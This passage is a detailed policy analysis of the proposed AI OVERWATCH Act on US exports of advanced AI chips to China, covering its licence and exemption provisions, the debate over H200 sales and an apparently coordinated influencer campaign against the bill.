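Khawam would nevertheless prefer to extend congressional review to the most powerful chips, with informal holds and no emergency waiver, instead of banning their sale to countries of concern. A ban reflects the threat as lawmakers see it when they vote, and it can stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone. Review can adapt to each sale and lets an administration quietly withdraw a proposal that Congress dislikes. But Khawam's alternative relies on cooperation that he expects to be missing. A president who wanted to sell Blackwell chips to China could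 notify Congress, veto a resolution blocking the sale and go ahead with the support of 34 senators.

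## Cancelled licences, the temporary freeze and the exemption for US cloud companies

Congress could review only the licences that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed after the AI OVERWATCH Act became law. By then BIS might already have licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers. The House texts would therefore cancel existing licences and stop BIS from granting new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. They would also let approved American cloud companies send chips to most other countries without a separate licence.

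The introduced text contains early versions of these provisions, and Khawam's description of the committee text includes all of them. The details here come from Congress's published text of the June amendment, except where the introduced text differs.

### Existing licences

The bill would cancel every existing licence to send covered chips to a country of concern on the day it became law. It would also cancel licences for buyers elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in such a country. BIS would not have to show that a buyer had broken any condition. The amendment has no waiver and gives companies no time to finish their orders.

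Suppose BIS had licensed Nvidia to send 50,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai, and Nvidia had delivered 10,000. The buyer could keep those, because Nvidia exported them under a valid licence, but Nvidia could not ship the other 40,000. If 5,000 of the undelivered chips were already in the United States for testing, they would have to stay there, even though Nvidia had paid the 25 percent tariff when they arrived. At $25,000 a chip, the tariff would be about $31 million, and the amendment does not provide for a refund. Nvidia could probably sell the chips to American customers instead.

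Chips already on their way to Shanghai are a harder case. When BIS tightens its own rules, it often adds a "savings clause" that lets goods in transit reach their destination. The amendment has no such clause. Nvidia could argue that the export took place when the chips left the United States, but it would have no guarantee that the delivery could go ahead.

The amendment also leaves open whether the old licence conditions would still bind the buyer of the 10,000 delivered chips. The buyer would need a new licence to transfer the chips to another Chinese company.

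The cancellation would end licences for the H20 as well as the H200. The H20 is a covered chip because of its fast memory, and BIS began granting licences for it in August 2025.

Most of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 had probably not reached China by November, when Nvidia stopped shipping. Cancelling Nvidia's licences would therefore cost the company little revenue at first, but it could no longer resume sales under them. Chipmakers never had a firm right to those sales, since the export regulations let BIS revoke a licence without notice. The bill would revoke all the licences at once, and BIS could not reinstate them.

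### The freeze and the Victory Strategy

BIS would then have to refuse every new application for a covered chip until 14 days after the administration submitted its "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" to Congress. Under the June amendment, BIS would have to issue each refusal within one business day, so companies would need to reapply after the freeze. The introduced text set no deadline, so BIS could have left applications pending and approved a batch of them when the freeze ended.

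The commerce secretary would write the strategy with the secretaries of defense, energy and state and the White House science office, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. It must include:

- a plan for the whole government to win the AI race;
- the security and economic consequences if China won it;
- the effect of giving countries of concern access to American and allied chips, chipmaking equipment and components;
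- recommended changes in US policy;
- an assessment of how chip exports would affect those countries' military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities;
- an assessment of China's chip production in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, compared with that of the United States and its allies.

In the production assessment, the administration must also answer two questions central to the dispute over H200 sales. The first is whether China would slow its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. The second is how capable the AI of countries of concern would be if they had only chips made at home with their own equipment. The administration must give this second estimate in numbers "to the extent feasible."

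The bill as introduced gave the production assessment to the Director of National Intelligence. The June amendment gives the commerce secretary the lead on the whole document. This change weakens the document as an independent check, because the Commerce Department approved the H200 sales and would be judging the case for its own policy.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee presented the requirement as a way to make the administration set out its strategy before any exports went ahead. But Congress would not have to approve the strategy, and the amendment sets no quality standard or deadline for it. The drafters did set deadlines for other tasks, allowing 90 days for the cloud company rules and 180 days for the first annual Defense Department report on the Chinese military's use of AI. For the strategy, they probably relied on the freeze to hurry the administration.

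### Submitting the strategy at once, or never

An administration that wanted to sell H200s could prepare the strategy while Congress was still debating the bill. If the June text became law unchanged on December 21, 2026, and the administration submitted the strategy that day, the dates would be:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2026 | Existing licences end and the freeze begins |
| January 4, 2027 | The freeze ends and Nvidia applies for a new licence |
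| February 3, 2027 | Earliest approval, if BIS notifies Congress on the day Nvidia applies |
| May 4, 2027 | Approval if BIS takes 90 days to review the application before notifying Congress |
| December 21, 2028 | BIS gains the power to change the bill's thresholds |

In this case the freeze would last only two weeks. Nvidia would lose more time to the new application and the 30-day notice to Congress, and far more if BIS could not certify that its buyers had no military ties. The committees could complain that a hurried strategy lacked substance, but the amendment gives them no power to send it back.

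If the administration never submitted the strategy, the freeze would become a permanent ban on covered chips, including the H20 and H200. Congress would have no licences to review, and BIS could not change the thresholds because the 24-month period would never begin. The 2018 act limits judicial review, so Nvidia would find it hard to force the administration to act.

A president who opposed chip sales could therefore stop them all without issuing a new rule. One who favoured sales could also delay the strategy and offer to submit it in return for a concession from Beijing. Once the administration had submitted the strategy, however, a later president could not restore the freeze by withdrawing it.

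### The 24-month lock on the thresholds

The thresholds for both covered and restricted chips would stay fixed for at least 24 months after Congress received the strategy. BIS could then change them by publishing a notice, if the change did no harm to national security and the government completed three steps:

1. The commerce secretary consults the two congressional committees at least 30 days before the change takes effect.
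2. The Commerce Department and other agencies update the strategy and send it to the committees, also at least 30 days before.
3. The Operating Committee for Export Policy approves the change by majority vote.

The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy sit on the Operating Committee. If each has one vote, three of the four would have to agree. This would protect against a change that only Commerce wanted, but less well against one the president wanted, because all four departments answer to the president. Congress would have a right to be consulted but no veto.

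The timing matters more because, even in the fastest case above, if the 30 days of consultation could not begin until the lock ended, the first change would take effect on January 20, 2029, the day Trump's term ends. Khawam says the lock would give Congress time to judge how the new system worked, but warns that scheduling the change for the end of a presidency "telegraphs distrust and invites resistance."

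By December 2028, Nvidia's B200 will be more than four years old. It may no longer be among the most powerful chips, but BIS would still have to deny licences to export it to China.

The lock would do little to stop BIS from tightening controls. The bill also covers any chip that BIS lists under 3A090, the control list entry for advanced chips, and the amendment does not freeze that entry as a whole. BIS could probably add weaker chips to it during the 24 months, which would bring them under congressional review. A chip removed from the entry would remain covered if it still met one of the bill's own numerical tests.

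### Who could become a trusted United States person

Khawam says that even sales to close allies can require complex licensing. For covered chips, the bill would exempt a trusted United States person from the general controls on exports to certain countries and from a rule about chips for supercomputers and advanced chipmaking. Rules against supplying blacklisted buyers would still apply.

The trusted company or its subsidiary would have to own and control the chips once they were running. It could not send them to Hong Kong, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes mainland China, Russia, Iraq and Lebanon. The bill as introduced excluded only its six countries of concern, so a trusted company could have used the exemption to send chips to Iraq.

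Every restricted chip is also a covered chip, so the exemption includes Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trusted company could install B200s in Warsaw, even though BIS would have to refuse a licence to export the same chips to a buyer in Shanghai.

BIS would have 90 days to seek public comments and write the qualifying rules. To qualify, a company would have to:

- protect its buildings, networks and remote access, and repair and dispose of chips securely;
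- keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States;
- have no more than 10 percent of its ultimate ownership, in total, in the hands of entities based mainly in countries of concern;
- check who its customers are;
- prefer chips and components from factories that support American chipmaking.

Khawam gives Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle as examples of providers that could qualify. The June amendment added the customer checks and the words "an aggregate" before "10 percent." Three Chinese funds with 6 percent each might have argued under the introduced text that none exceeded the limit, but under the June text their combined 18 percent would disqualify the company.

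The ownership limit does not count investors from other countries. The 2018 act treats a company organised under American law as a US person, so a Delaware company wholly owned by an Emirati fund could pass the ownership test. BIS could still write a stricter standard into its rules.

Each year a company would have to undergo an audit or provide a signed "attestation" that it had met every requirement except the preference for certain factories. An outside auditor could find a failure that the company had missed or hidden, but if BIS accepted attestations alone, it would be relying on companies to report their own breaches.

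### A data centre in Poland and one in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a trusted company with 300,000 B200s in the United States and 100,000 abroad wants to put another 50,000 in a data centre near Warsaw. It would then have 150,000 of its 450,000 chips abroad, or one third, so under the two rules it could ship them without applying for a licence. Polish businesses could rent computing time on the chips. If the company sold the servers to a Polish telephone operator, the exemption would no longer apply. The exemption would probably also not apply if the company kept legal ownership but let the operator run the machines, because the company must also keep control.

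The company then plans a larger site in Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates is not under a US arms embargo, so the same exemption applies. It could install 150,000 B200s there, which would bring the company's total abroad to 300,000, exactly half of its computing power, and one more chip would put the majority outside the United States.

A local partner could own the land and the building, as long as the American company owned and controlled the chips. A joint venture that bought the chips might not qualify, because the amendment does not define "subsidiary" or set a minimum ownership share for the American company.

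The calculation uses total processing performance, so newer chips use up the foreign allowance faster. A company with 300,000 H200s at home has a domestic total of about 4.7 billion (300,000 × 15,832). If it put 150,000 B200s abroad, their total would be 5.4 billion (150,000 × 36,000), and the company would break the limit despite having twice as many chips at home.

The amendment sets no limit per country, so a company could place the whole foreign half in Abu Dhabi. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have capped the share of computing power that a similar American company could place in any one country outside a group of close allies at 7 percent, but Trump's officials abandoned the rule before companies had to comply.

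### Arguments over the exemption

Supporters want allies to use American AI while the United States keeps control of the chips. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), describing the same exemption in the Senate bill of April 30, said that allies would get the best AI while the United States kept ownership, oversight and "strategic leverage". FDD Action (2026) described the exemption as a fast track to allies for trusted American companies. According to Khawam, it seems meant to keep these countries from turning to Chinese suppliers.

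In a related proposal, *America's AI Exports Program*, from the Washington research group Institute for Progress, recommends that the government's programme to promote AI exports support cloud services that American companies run abroad. Some of the administration's diplomacy already fits this model. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes multibillion-dollar agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that involve major American cloud and chip companies.

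American ownership protects chips less well in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia, because a foreign government controls the electricity supply and the border and could seize the building in a dispute. When a project needs a licence, BIS can examine it and set conditions for that site. Under the exemption, BIS would review the company when it applied for trusted status, and the company could then build a very large data centre without another review. The exemption does not forbid Chinese firms from renting the chips remotely, so the company's own customer checks would have to deal with them.

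Some opponents think the bill as a whole would drive allies away. In *Say no to veto* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Mario Ottero of the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity argues that political uncertainty would make the United States an unreliable supplier and that other countries might remove American components from their systems. The sudden cancellation of Chinese licences could add to that worry. But the bill would not cancel a Polish or Japanese company's licence unless the company had a Chinese parent or the chips were going to a country of concern, and the exemption would make some exports to allies more predictable.

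Ottero's warning applies more strongly to countries that want to own their AI data centres. A Japanese cloud company could not use the exemption to buy its own chips. The amendment requires BIS only to "consider options" for extending the exemption to certain allied countries, and sets no deadline for a decision. IFP notes that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria want more control over their technology, which gives them reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing. Renting from an American company would give them computing power but not that control, and a Chinese supplier could offer to sell them the machines.

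## The arguments for and against selling AI chips to China

Supporters and opponents of selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China both say they want America to stay ahead of China in AI. They disagree mainly about the effect of each extra chip. If the buyer would otherwise have used Huawei's chips, the sale takes business from Huawei and gives China little that it lacked. But if Huawei could not have supplied the buyer, the sale adds to China's total computing power.

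### The case for selling

David Sacks argued for the sales from inside the White House, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for them in public. Their case has four premises:

1. China will have AI chips whatever the United States does.
2. A ban gives Huawei a home market without American competition.
3. Sales keep Chinese developers working on American technology.
4. Sales bring in money that American companies can spend on research.

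Huang defended the claim about China's own supply in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Chinese factories make AI chips with a "7-nanometre" process, which is older than the one TSMC uses for Nvidia. Huang argued that Chinese companies can link more of these weaker chips together because they have plenty of electricity and empty data centres. When Patel objected that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had only a third to a half of the H200's performance, Huang replied that Chinese companies "use twice as many."

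That works only if Huawei can make twice as many chips. Patel also noted that spare electricity is an argument against selling chips to China, because if China has powered buildings waiting for chips, each imported chip adds to the country's computing capacity.

Huang said in the same interview that the United States had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else. He still thought China had enough, because a dangerous AI model needed much less than the United States had. His example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds weaknesses in software, which he said Anthropic had trained on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing. But an attacker also needs chips to run such a model, and with more chips they can run more copies and do more damage.

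The argument about Huawei's home market has better support. Huang complained in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to Fortune (2025). *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, almost 14 times as much. Nearly all of that growth came after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its limits in October 2023.

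Beijing would have supported Huawei with or without export controls. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, was the FDD witness at Mast's hearing in January 2026. He estimated that China had put $145 billion into its chip industry since 2014, years before the controls on AI chips, and said it had set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025. A ban gives Huawei customers on top of those subsidies. But as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, letting Nvidia back in would not reduce its sales.

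### Whether sales would make China dependent

The dependence argument is that if Chinese developers keep using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, their models will run best on Nvidia chips, and so will the products that other countries build on those models. Adapting programs written for CUDA to another company's chips takes time and money. Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei chips first. Sacks also argued, in Khawam's summary, that the United States keeps some leverage over Chinese AI systems that run on American chips.

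Patel answered that American AI companies already run their models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. He added that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China and Chinese competitors still overtook them. Huang replied that switching computer systems is much harder than switching cars. He pointed to x86 and ARM, two processor designs that have kept their users because so much software depends on them.

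Pottinger called the idea of China being "addicted" to American chips a myth. He cited Wei Shaojun, a Chinese industry official, who said China would import chips to catch up. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch called the addiction argument "ridiculous."

Huang is right that software habits last, but they don't necessarily give Washington leverage. Leverage requires a believable threat to cut off supply, and that threat gives Beijing a reason to accept the difficulty of switching away from American chips. The Trump administration made the threat believable in April 2025, when it announced the ban on the H20.

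### What the sales would pay for

McGuire noted in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. Restoring that share would bring in far more than H200 sales have, and Nvidia would presumably spend some of the money on research.

McGuire wrote that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. If the company is short of chips, a chip sold to China might replace one that an American customer would have bought, and the sale would add little to Nvidia's research budget.

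### The case against selling

Mast, Pottinger, McGuire and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, oppose the sales. Their case also has four premises:

1. A shortage of computing power is the main thing holding China back in AI.
2. Chinese factories cannot make enough good chips to end the shortage.
3. American chips would strengthen the Chinese military.
4. American chips would help Chinese AI companies catch up with American ones.

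The day before the committee vote, Amodei said selling the chips was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Huang later called that sort of comparison "lunacy." The comparison fails because most H200s would do ordinary commercial work, which nuclear weapons cannot do.

Amodei's underlying argument does not depend on the comparison. In an earlier essay quoted by 404 Media, he argued that if the United States and China both had very powerful AI, China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses and so take the lead. He wrote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

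Anthropic has interests on both sides. Nvidia is a major investor in the company, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out, so Amodei was criticising one of his backers. But Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that would get the chips.

Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told senators in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant "controllable factor" in China's progress (Chhabra (2025)). A government can block shipments of chips but can't prevent Chinese researchers from having good ideas.

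The Trump administration had once said that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, opened his remarks at Mast's hearing with the administration's words, then admitted that he had copied them.

### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Some of the best evidence for a shortage comes from China. At a conference at Tsinghua University on January 10, 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave a Chinese company at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world in AI within five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap with the United States might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent blamed production capacity, including the equipment China needs to make its own chips. Pottinger quoted all three to the committee. Lin also said American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's,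 according to FDD Action.

DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies and found the results unacceptable, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by JL (2026) in *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips*. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper.

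Chinese AI developers who complain of a chip shortage have some reason to exaggerate, because complaining may get them subsidies from Beijing or permission to import. But they also have a reason to play the shortage down, since they need to reassure investors and customers, and rival companies have given much the same account.

Huang's best reply is that better methods can replace chips. He told Patel that most advances in AI had come from algorithms, and that Chinese researchers had become inventive because they were short of computing power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) answers that finding better methods takes many experiments, so the company with more chips can test more ideas. That argument seems right, but neither side has measured how much of a chip shortage better algorithms can make up for.

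### How far behind Chinese chips are

McGuire supplied most of the numbers in the debate. In December 2025 he compared the total processing performance of the chips in the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei had published that year. He found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

The fivefold figure describes Nvidia's newest chips, which Trump had not agreed to sell. Huawei's 910C has about 80 percent of the H200's computing power on paper, but the difference is larger in practice. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as the H100, which has the same computing power as the H200 but slower memory. By that measure, one H200 does the work of about 1.7 Huawei chips (1 ÷ 0.6), and a buyer with enough Huawei chips could make up the difference.

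The seventeenfold figure is a forecast that depends on both companies keeping to their plans. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire himself gave different ratios, about four at present and 26 in late 2027. The ratio depends heavily on which two planned chips one compares.

Quantity matters more than quality for the H200 decision. McGuire multiplied each chip's performance by an assumed number of chips, with a median and a high case for Huawei:

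| McGuire's assumptions and result | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | about 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its output doubles each year, because McGuire expected Nvidia's chips to improve much faster.

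McGuire then considered what would happen if Nvidia sent three million H200s to China in 2026. In the high estimate, Huawei makes a million 910Cs that year and a million Ascend 950s, which have weaker specifications. Even if each chip counted as 80 percent of an H200, Huawei's output would equal 1.6 million H200s, just over half the imports. He concluded that China could not match the imports with its own production before 2028 or 2029.

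The weak point in McGuire's argument is the figure of three million chips. Khawam estimates that the rule BIS published a month later, in January, limited sales to about 900,000. That is still more than half of the high estimate of Huawei's output, but it would give China a much smaller increase than McGuire described.

### Other estimates of Chinese production

Nobody outside China knows how many AI chips Huawei makes. McGuire collected several estimates for 2025. The Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get enough dies for perhaps 1.5 million chips but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because it lacked high-bandwidth memory.

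Mast criticized China's chip manufacturing, telling the January hearing that if Chinese chipmakers tried to make 100 advanced chips, they would be lucky to get 30 that worked (House Foreign Affairs Committee). He gave no source for the figure.

Some of Huawei's chips also contain dies made abroad. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) reports that TSMC made about three million dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, in breach of the controls, and equates them to about one million H100s. Huawei's sales in 2025 may therefore overstate what Chinese factories could produce once that stock ran out.

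Other forecasters are less pessimistic about China. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, but he gave no breakdown. Futurum expects China to stop depending on foreign AI processors in 2027 or 2028. However, it calls them "the hard one" because Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese hardware is behind but catching up in the links between chips, where Huawei's newest network has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

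McGuire's estimates have had the most influence in Washington. Pottinger and FDD Action repeated his ratios, and Anthropic used his estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. All three rely on the same assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Sacks said American chips were only one to two years ahead of China's, according to the Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal*. Amodei said they were "many years" ahead. Huawei's plans are closer to Amodei's view. In September 2025 the company expected to release its first chip more powerful than the H200, the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027, about three years after the H200 went on sale.

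### Evidence on military use

Pottinger told Congress that H200s would help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones and much else. His testimony describes what the chips could do but cites no case of the Chinese military using one.

The best-documented route from American chips to the Chinese military is through AI models. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying commercially developed AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. It also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. If these claims are right, the Chinese military has benefited from American chips without needing to own them.

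Nvidia has said that the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips, according to Roll Call. Even if that is true, a civilian company could train a model on Nvidia chips and supply it to the military.

The military argument depends largely on the commercial one. An army that wants a few hundred good chips can probably find them in a country with hundreds of thousands. Refusing to sell H200s to Alibaba or Tencent would therefore do little to keep chips from the army compared with how much it would limit Chinese models, which would affect the army later, when it used those models.

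### What more chips would do for Chinese companies

McGuire imagined Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance splitting three million H200s equally. Each would have 750,000, almost three times the capacity of xAI's Colossus in Memphis (equivalent to 275,000 H200s), which he called the largest data centre then operating. Chinese companies could then train much larger models at home.

McGuire also thought H200s would let Chinese companies offer cheap data centres to developing countries, using either the American chips or Huawei chips that China no longer needed at home. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he knew of no large cluster of AI chips outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

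Huang feared the same outcome, but he thought the controls would cause it. He expected them to produce a complete Chinese system of chips and models, which Chinese companies would then sell across Asia, Africa and the Middle East. By September 2026 Huawei was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That lends Huang's fear some support, but Huawei cannot fill its orders at home, so it will have few chips to export.

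### Huawei's output in 2026

In September 2026, Huawei moved up the training version of the Ascend 960 by three quarters, to early 2027, which is sooner than McGuire expected. If that chip only just beats the H200 and Nvidia keeps to its plans, McGuire's ratio of seventeen for late 2027 drops to about fourteen (17 × 0.8).

Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). This is strong evidence for the opponents' claim about Chinese factories, because a company has little to gain from telling customers it can't supply them.

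Huawei looks stronger when judged by market share. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, described the two companies as set to dominate chip sales for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected domestic chips to take 90% of the market. In the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

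Those shares measure sales, and Chinese companies would have bought more chips if they could. Because Nvidia is absent from the market, Huawei can outsell it without meeting demand. Huang was right that China would have its own chips, but through 2026 it did not have enough.

### Beijing's limits on purchases

Within days of Trump's December announcement, Sacks was unsure his own strategy would work, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). "They're rejecting our chips," he said, and he thought China was doing so because it wanted semiconductor independence (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

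Beijing's own limits on H200 purchases in 2026 mostly bore out that doubt. The American ban may have helped create Beijing's policy, as Huang believes, but the policy kept protecting Huawei's market after Washington lifted the ban.

McGuire thought China had refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic. If so, the tactic worked, because Beijing then got an offer of much better chips. Yet it let in very few of them. It may have been holding out for Blackwells, but a wish for independence explains its behaviour at least as well.

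Nvidia's reported sales in the quarter to October equal at most about 96,000 H200s, or 3 percent of the three million in McGuire's scenario. Neither his scenario nor the claim that large sales would keep Chinese developers loyal to Nvidia was therefore ever tested.

### Chinese models in 2026

Chinese models seem to be only months behind American ones, though one might expect a larger gap if computing power were as decisive as opponents of chip sales say. Around the end of 2025, Sacks put the American lead at about six months. In January the head of Google DeepMind said that China was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). In May Anthropic estimated the lead at "at least several months." These estimates are rough, but they show no sudden widening of the gap.

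One explanation is that clever methods made up for the missing chips. Anthropic prefers the explanation that Chinese companies got American computing power through smuggling and foreign data centres, and also trained their models on the outputs of American models. It cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

If that report is right, it weakens both sides' arguments. The controls did not stop China's leading companies from using American computing power. But those companies went abroad to use Nvidia chips when they could have bought Huawei's at home, so they kept using American technology even without large H200 sales to the mainland.

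### What remains a forecast

By the end of 2026 the evidence supported the claims that Chinese developers were short of computing power, that Huawei could not yet supply them, and that Huawei had gained from Nvidia's absence. The larger predictions were still unresolved. The size of the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips will depend on the products they ship in 2027. The dependence argument can be properly tested only when Huawei has chips to spare and Chinese developers can choose freely between its chips and Nvidia's.

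CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes a middle position, that export controls can slow China's efforts but cannot stop them. On that view, the case for refusing a sale depends on how much a delay is worth. Patel told Huang that the next few years were critical because AI would soon be capable of serious cyberattacks and defenders needed time to prepare. Huang replied that, if so, the world's AI models should be running on American technology during those years.

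## David Sacks, Nvidia and the online campaign against the bill

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in early January 2026. "Export control has been assigned to Commerce for good reason," he said, according to Punchbowl News, adding that one "source in the government to enforce laws" was enough. But the bill would leave enforcement with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and add congressional review.

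Few people outside Washington had noticed the bill until January 15, the day the January rule took effect and six days before the committee vote.

### Thirteen posts in 27 hours

At 10:49 a.m. Eastern time that day, Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, wrote on X that the bill was "a Trojan horse" and that Democrats were lying to House Republicans about it. Six minutes later, the economist Peter St Onge posted that it would "strip Trump" of control over chip exports. By the next afternoon, 12 accounts had published 13 posts against the bill. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* lists the posts with their times. The accounts had about 9.2 million followers in total, though many people presumably follow more than one.

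The best-known critic was Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with 1.8 million followers, who called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight." The Hill (2026) reported that she also urged lawmakers to "kill the bill."

David Sacks, then still at the White House, joined in the same day by reposting an account called Wall Street Mav with the comment "Correct." The original post, from 6:20 p.m., said that the bill would take away Trump's authority as commander in chief, and that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind it.

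Sacks's endorsement did not start the campaign, because eight of the other posts were already online by 6:20, the first for more than seven hours. Model Republic acknowledged that he might have meant to endorse only the argument about presidential power. But Sacks did not separate that argument from the claim about who was behind the bill, so a reader would have assumed he accepted both.

### What the shared wording shows

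Tyler Johnston wrote the Model Republic article, which appeared on January 17. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows the AI industry and takes no position on the bill. Johnston counted the accounts that had used similar language:

- eight wrote about winning or losing the "AI race";
- seven wrote that the bill would "strip" Trump of power;
- four wrote that it would give Democrats or Congress a "veto";
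- three named Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House;
- two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners";
- two typed "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I.

The typing error is much better evidence than the other similarities. Politicians of both parties talk about an AI race, and Trump's supporters often accuse opponents of trying to strip him of power. But few people would type the wrong character by accident. Someone copying text could easily carry the error along, because the two characters look almost the same on a screen.

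Two of the posts contained the error, Joey Mannarino's and one made three hours later by an account called Not Jerome Powell, which might have copied it from him. But the later post also shares the words "House Republicans are being lied to" with Parscale's and "Deep State partners" with Ryan Fournier's, so its writer would have had to borrow from three separate posts. It is simpler to suppose that all four people had seen the same text.

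Wall Street Mav's post, which Sacks endorsed, opens much like one published 50 minutes earlier by the account Not Jerome Powell. Both start with an explanation of why the "Overwatch Act is being proposed," then turn to Trump's authority as commander in chief.

There is therefore good evidence that several of the accounts worked from shared material, but the evidence is weaker for the rest. St Onge and an account called Fight With Memes made the same general complaint about Congress, though in words that anyone might have chosen. Johnston also considered the innocent explanation that talking points had spread through a close-knit political community and people posted them because they agreed.

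### Who, if anyone, paid

Johnston suspected Influenceable, a company that recruits conservative social media figures to promote causes and films. The Texas Tribune (2023) had reported that the company's recruits did not disclose their business relationship with it. In one campaign, they defended Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, after his impeachment. In March 2025 the journalist Nick Sortor revealed that Influenceable had offered influencers $1,000 or more per post to criticise a plan to stop food-aid recipients from buying soda. The company supplied the talking points.

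Six of the 12 accounts had some connection to Influenceable or its past campaigns, according to Model Republic. Parscale's company is a partner of Influenceable. Wall Street Mav and another account, Defiant L's, had acknowledged paid partnerships when they promoted a film that Influenceable also marketed. The links for Loomer and Fournier are weaker. Both defended Paxton and promoted *Sound of Freedom*, a film about child trafficking that was popular with conservatives, but plenty of people did both without being paid.

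In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston later reported a stronger link: Gentry Gevers, who had posted against Mast's bill, had worked as a recruiter for Influenceable. Johnston called this "not a smoking gun," because the same influencers may work for several firms or join a campaign unpaid.

The later article followed a similar burst of posts in February against a Florida bill to regulate data centres. That burst also lasted about 27 hours, but Fournier was the only person who took part in both. Johnston now wrote that the January evidence had pointed to a paid operation, probably run by Influenceable. In January he had written that he did not know whether the firm was involved, and that perhaps no organisation was. The discovery about Gevers justifies only some of his added confidence.

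Nobody has published a contract, a payment record or the document the influencers might have copied from. On a Friday night, hours before publication, Model Republic sent questions to Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine account holders it could reach, and none of them answered. Loomer has strongly denied taking money for her posts in general. The Wall Street Journal has reported that she received funding from entities with aligned political interests, but that report did not concern these posts.

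Nvidia had the clearest motive, because the bill threatened sales worth billions of dollars. But AMD also had a chip to sell under the January rule, and some of Trump's supporters would have defended his authority without being paid. Khawam notes that Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the campaign. The posts' wording is not evidence of Nvidia's involvement either, since the influencers warned about Democrats and the deep state, while Huang had argued that one agency should handle export controls.

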